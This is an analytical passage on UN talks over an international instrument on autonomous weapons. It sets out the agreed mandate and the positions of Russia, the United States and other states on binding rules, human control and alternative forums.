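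Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland. Countries agreed on the weaker word "elaborate" instead. The expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 recommend what legal form it should take. The instrument will cover how to apply and implement humanitarian law, along with other possible measures. That description suits governments that want to explain existing rules more than it suits those that want new ones, although "other possible measures" leaves room for a ban on targeting people.

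In September, Russia's delegate had said, in the English interpretation, that Russia did "not see any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and saw big advantages in autonomous weapons that could reduce harm. He called human control important for complying with the law, but said that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". Russia accepts the control criterion in principle but rejects any common standard for it, so two armies could use the same weapon in very different ways and both claim to control it.

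The United States took a different line at the same meeting. Its delegate said the group "simply needs more time" on issues such as how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons, though he did not reject a treaty. He wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. His argument has some merit because the September text leaves hard questions open, but years of technical work would also postpone any decision on binding rules. In November, the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which Yeni Şafak cites. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) adds Israel to the opponents.

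Other governments fall between these positions. India wanted more deliberation and warned against "stigmatization of emerging technologies", which is one of the ways campaigners turned opinion against mines. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept but did not say in its short statement whether the result should be binding. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for less. Switzerland preferred a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate" would not resolve anything, and Panama proposed cutting the talks to five days a year if they merely continued as before.

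Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots suggested this before the conference. Governments similarly avoided the CCW's veto by negotiating the cluster munitions ban outside it. But Russia called other forums counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against leaving the CCW because its members include states with very different military interests. A majority in another forum could adopt the ban on targeting people that the September text lacks, but it could not make Russia or the United States join.
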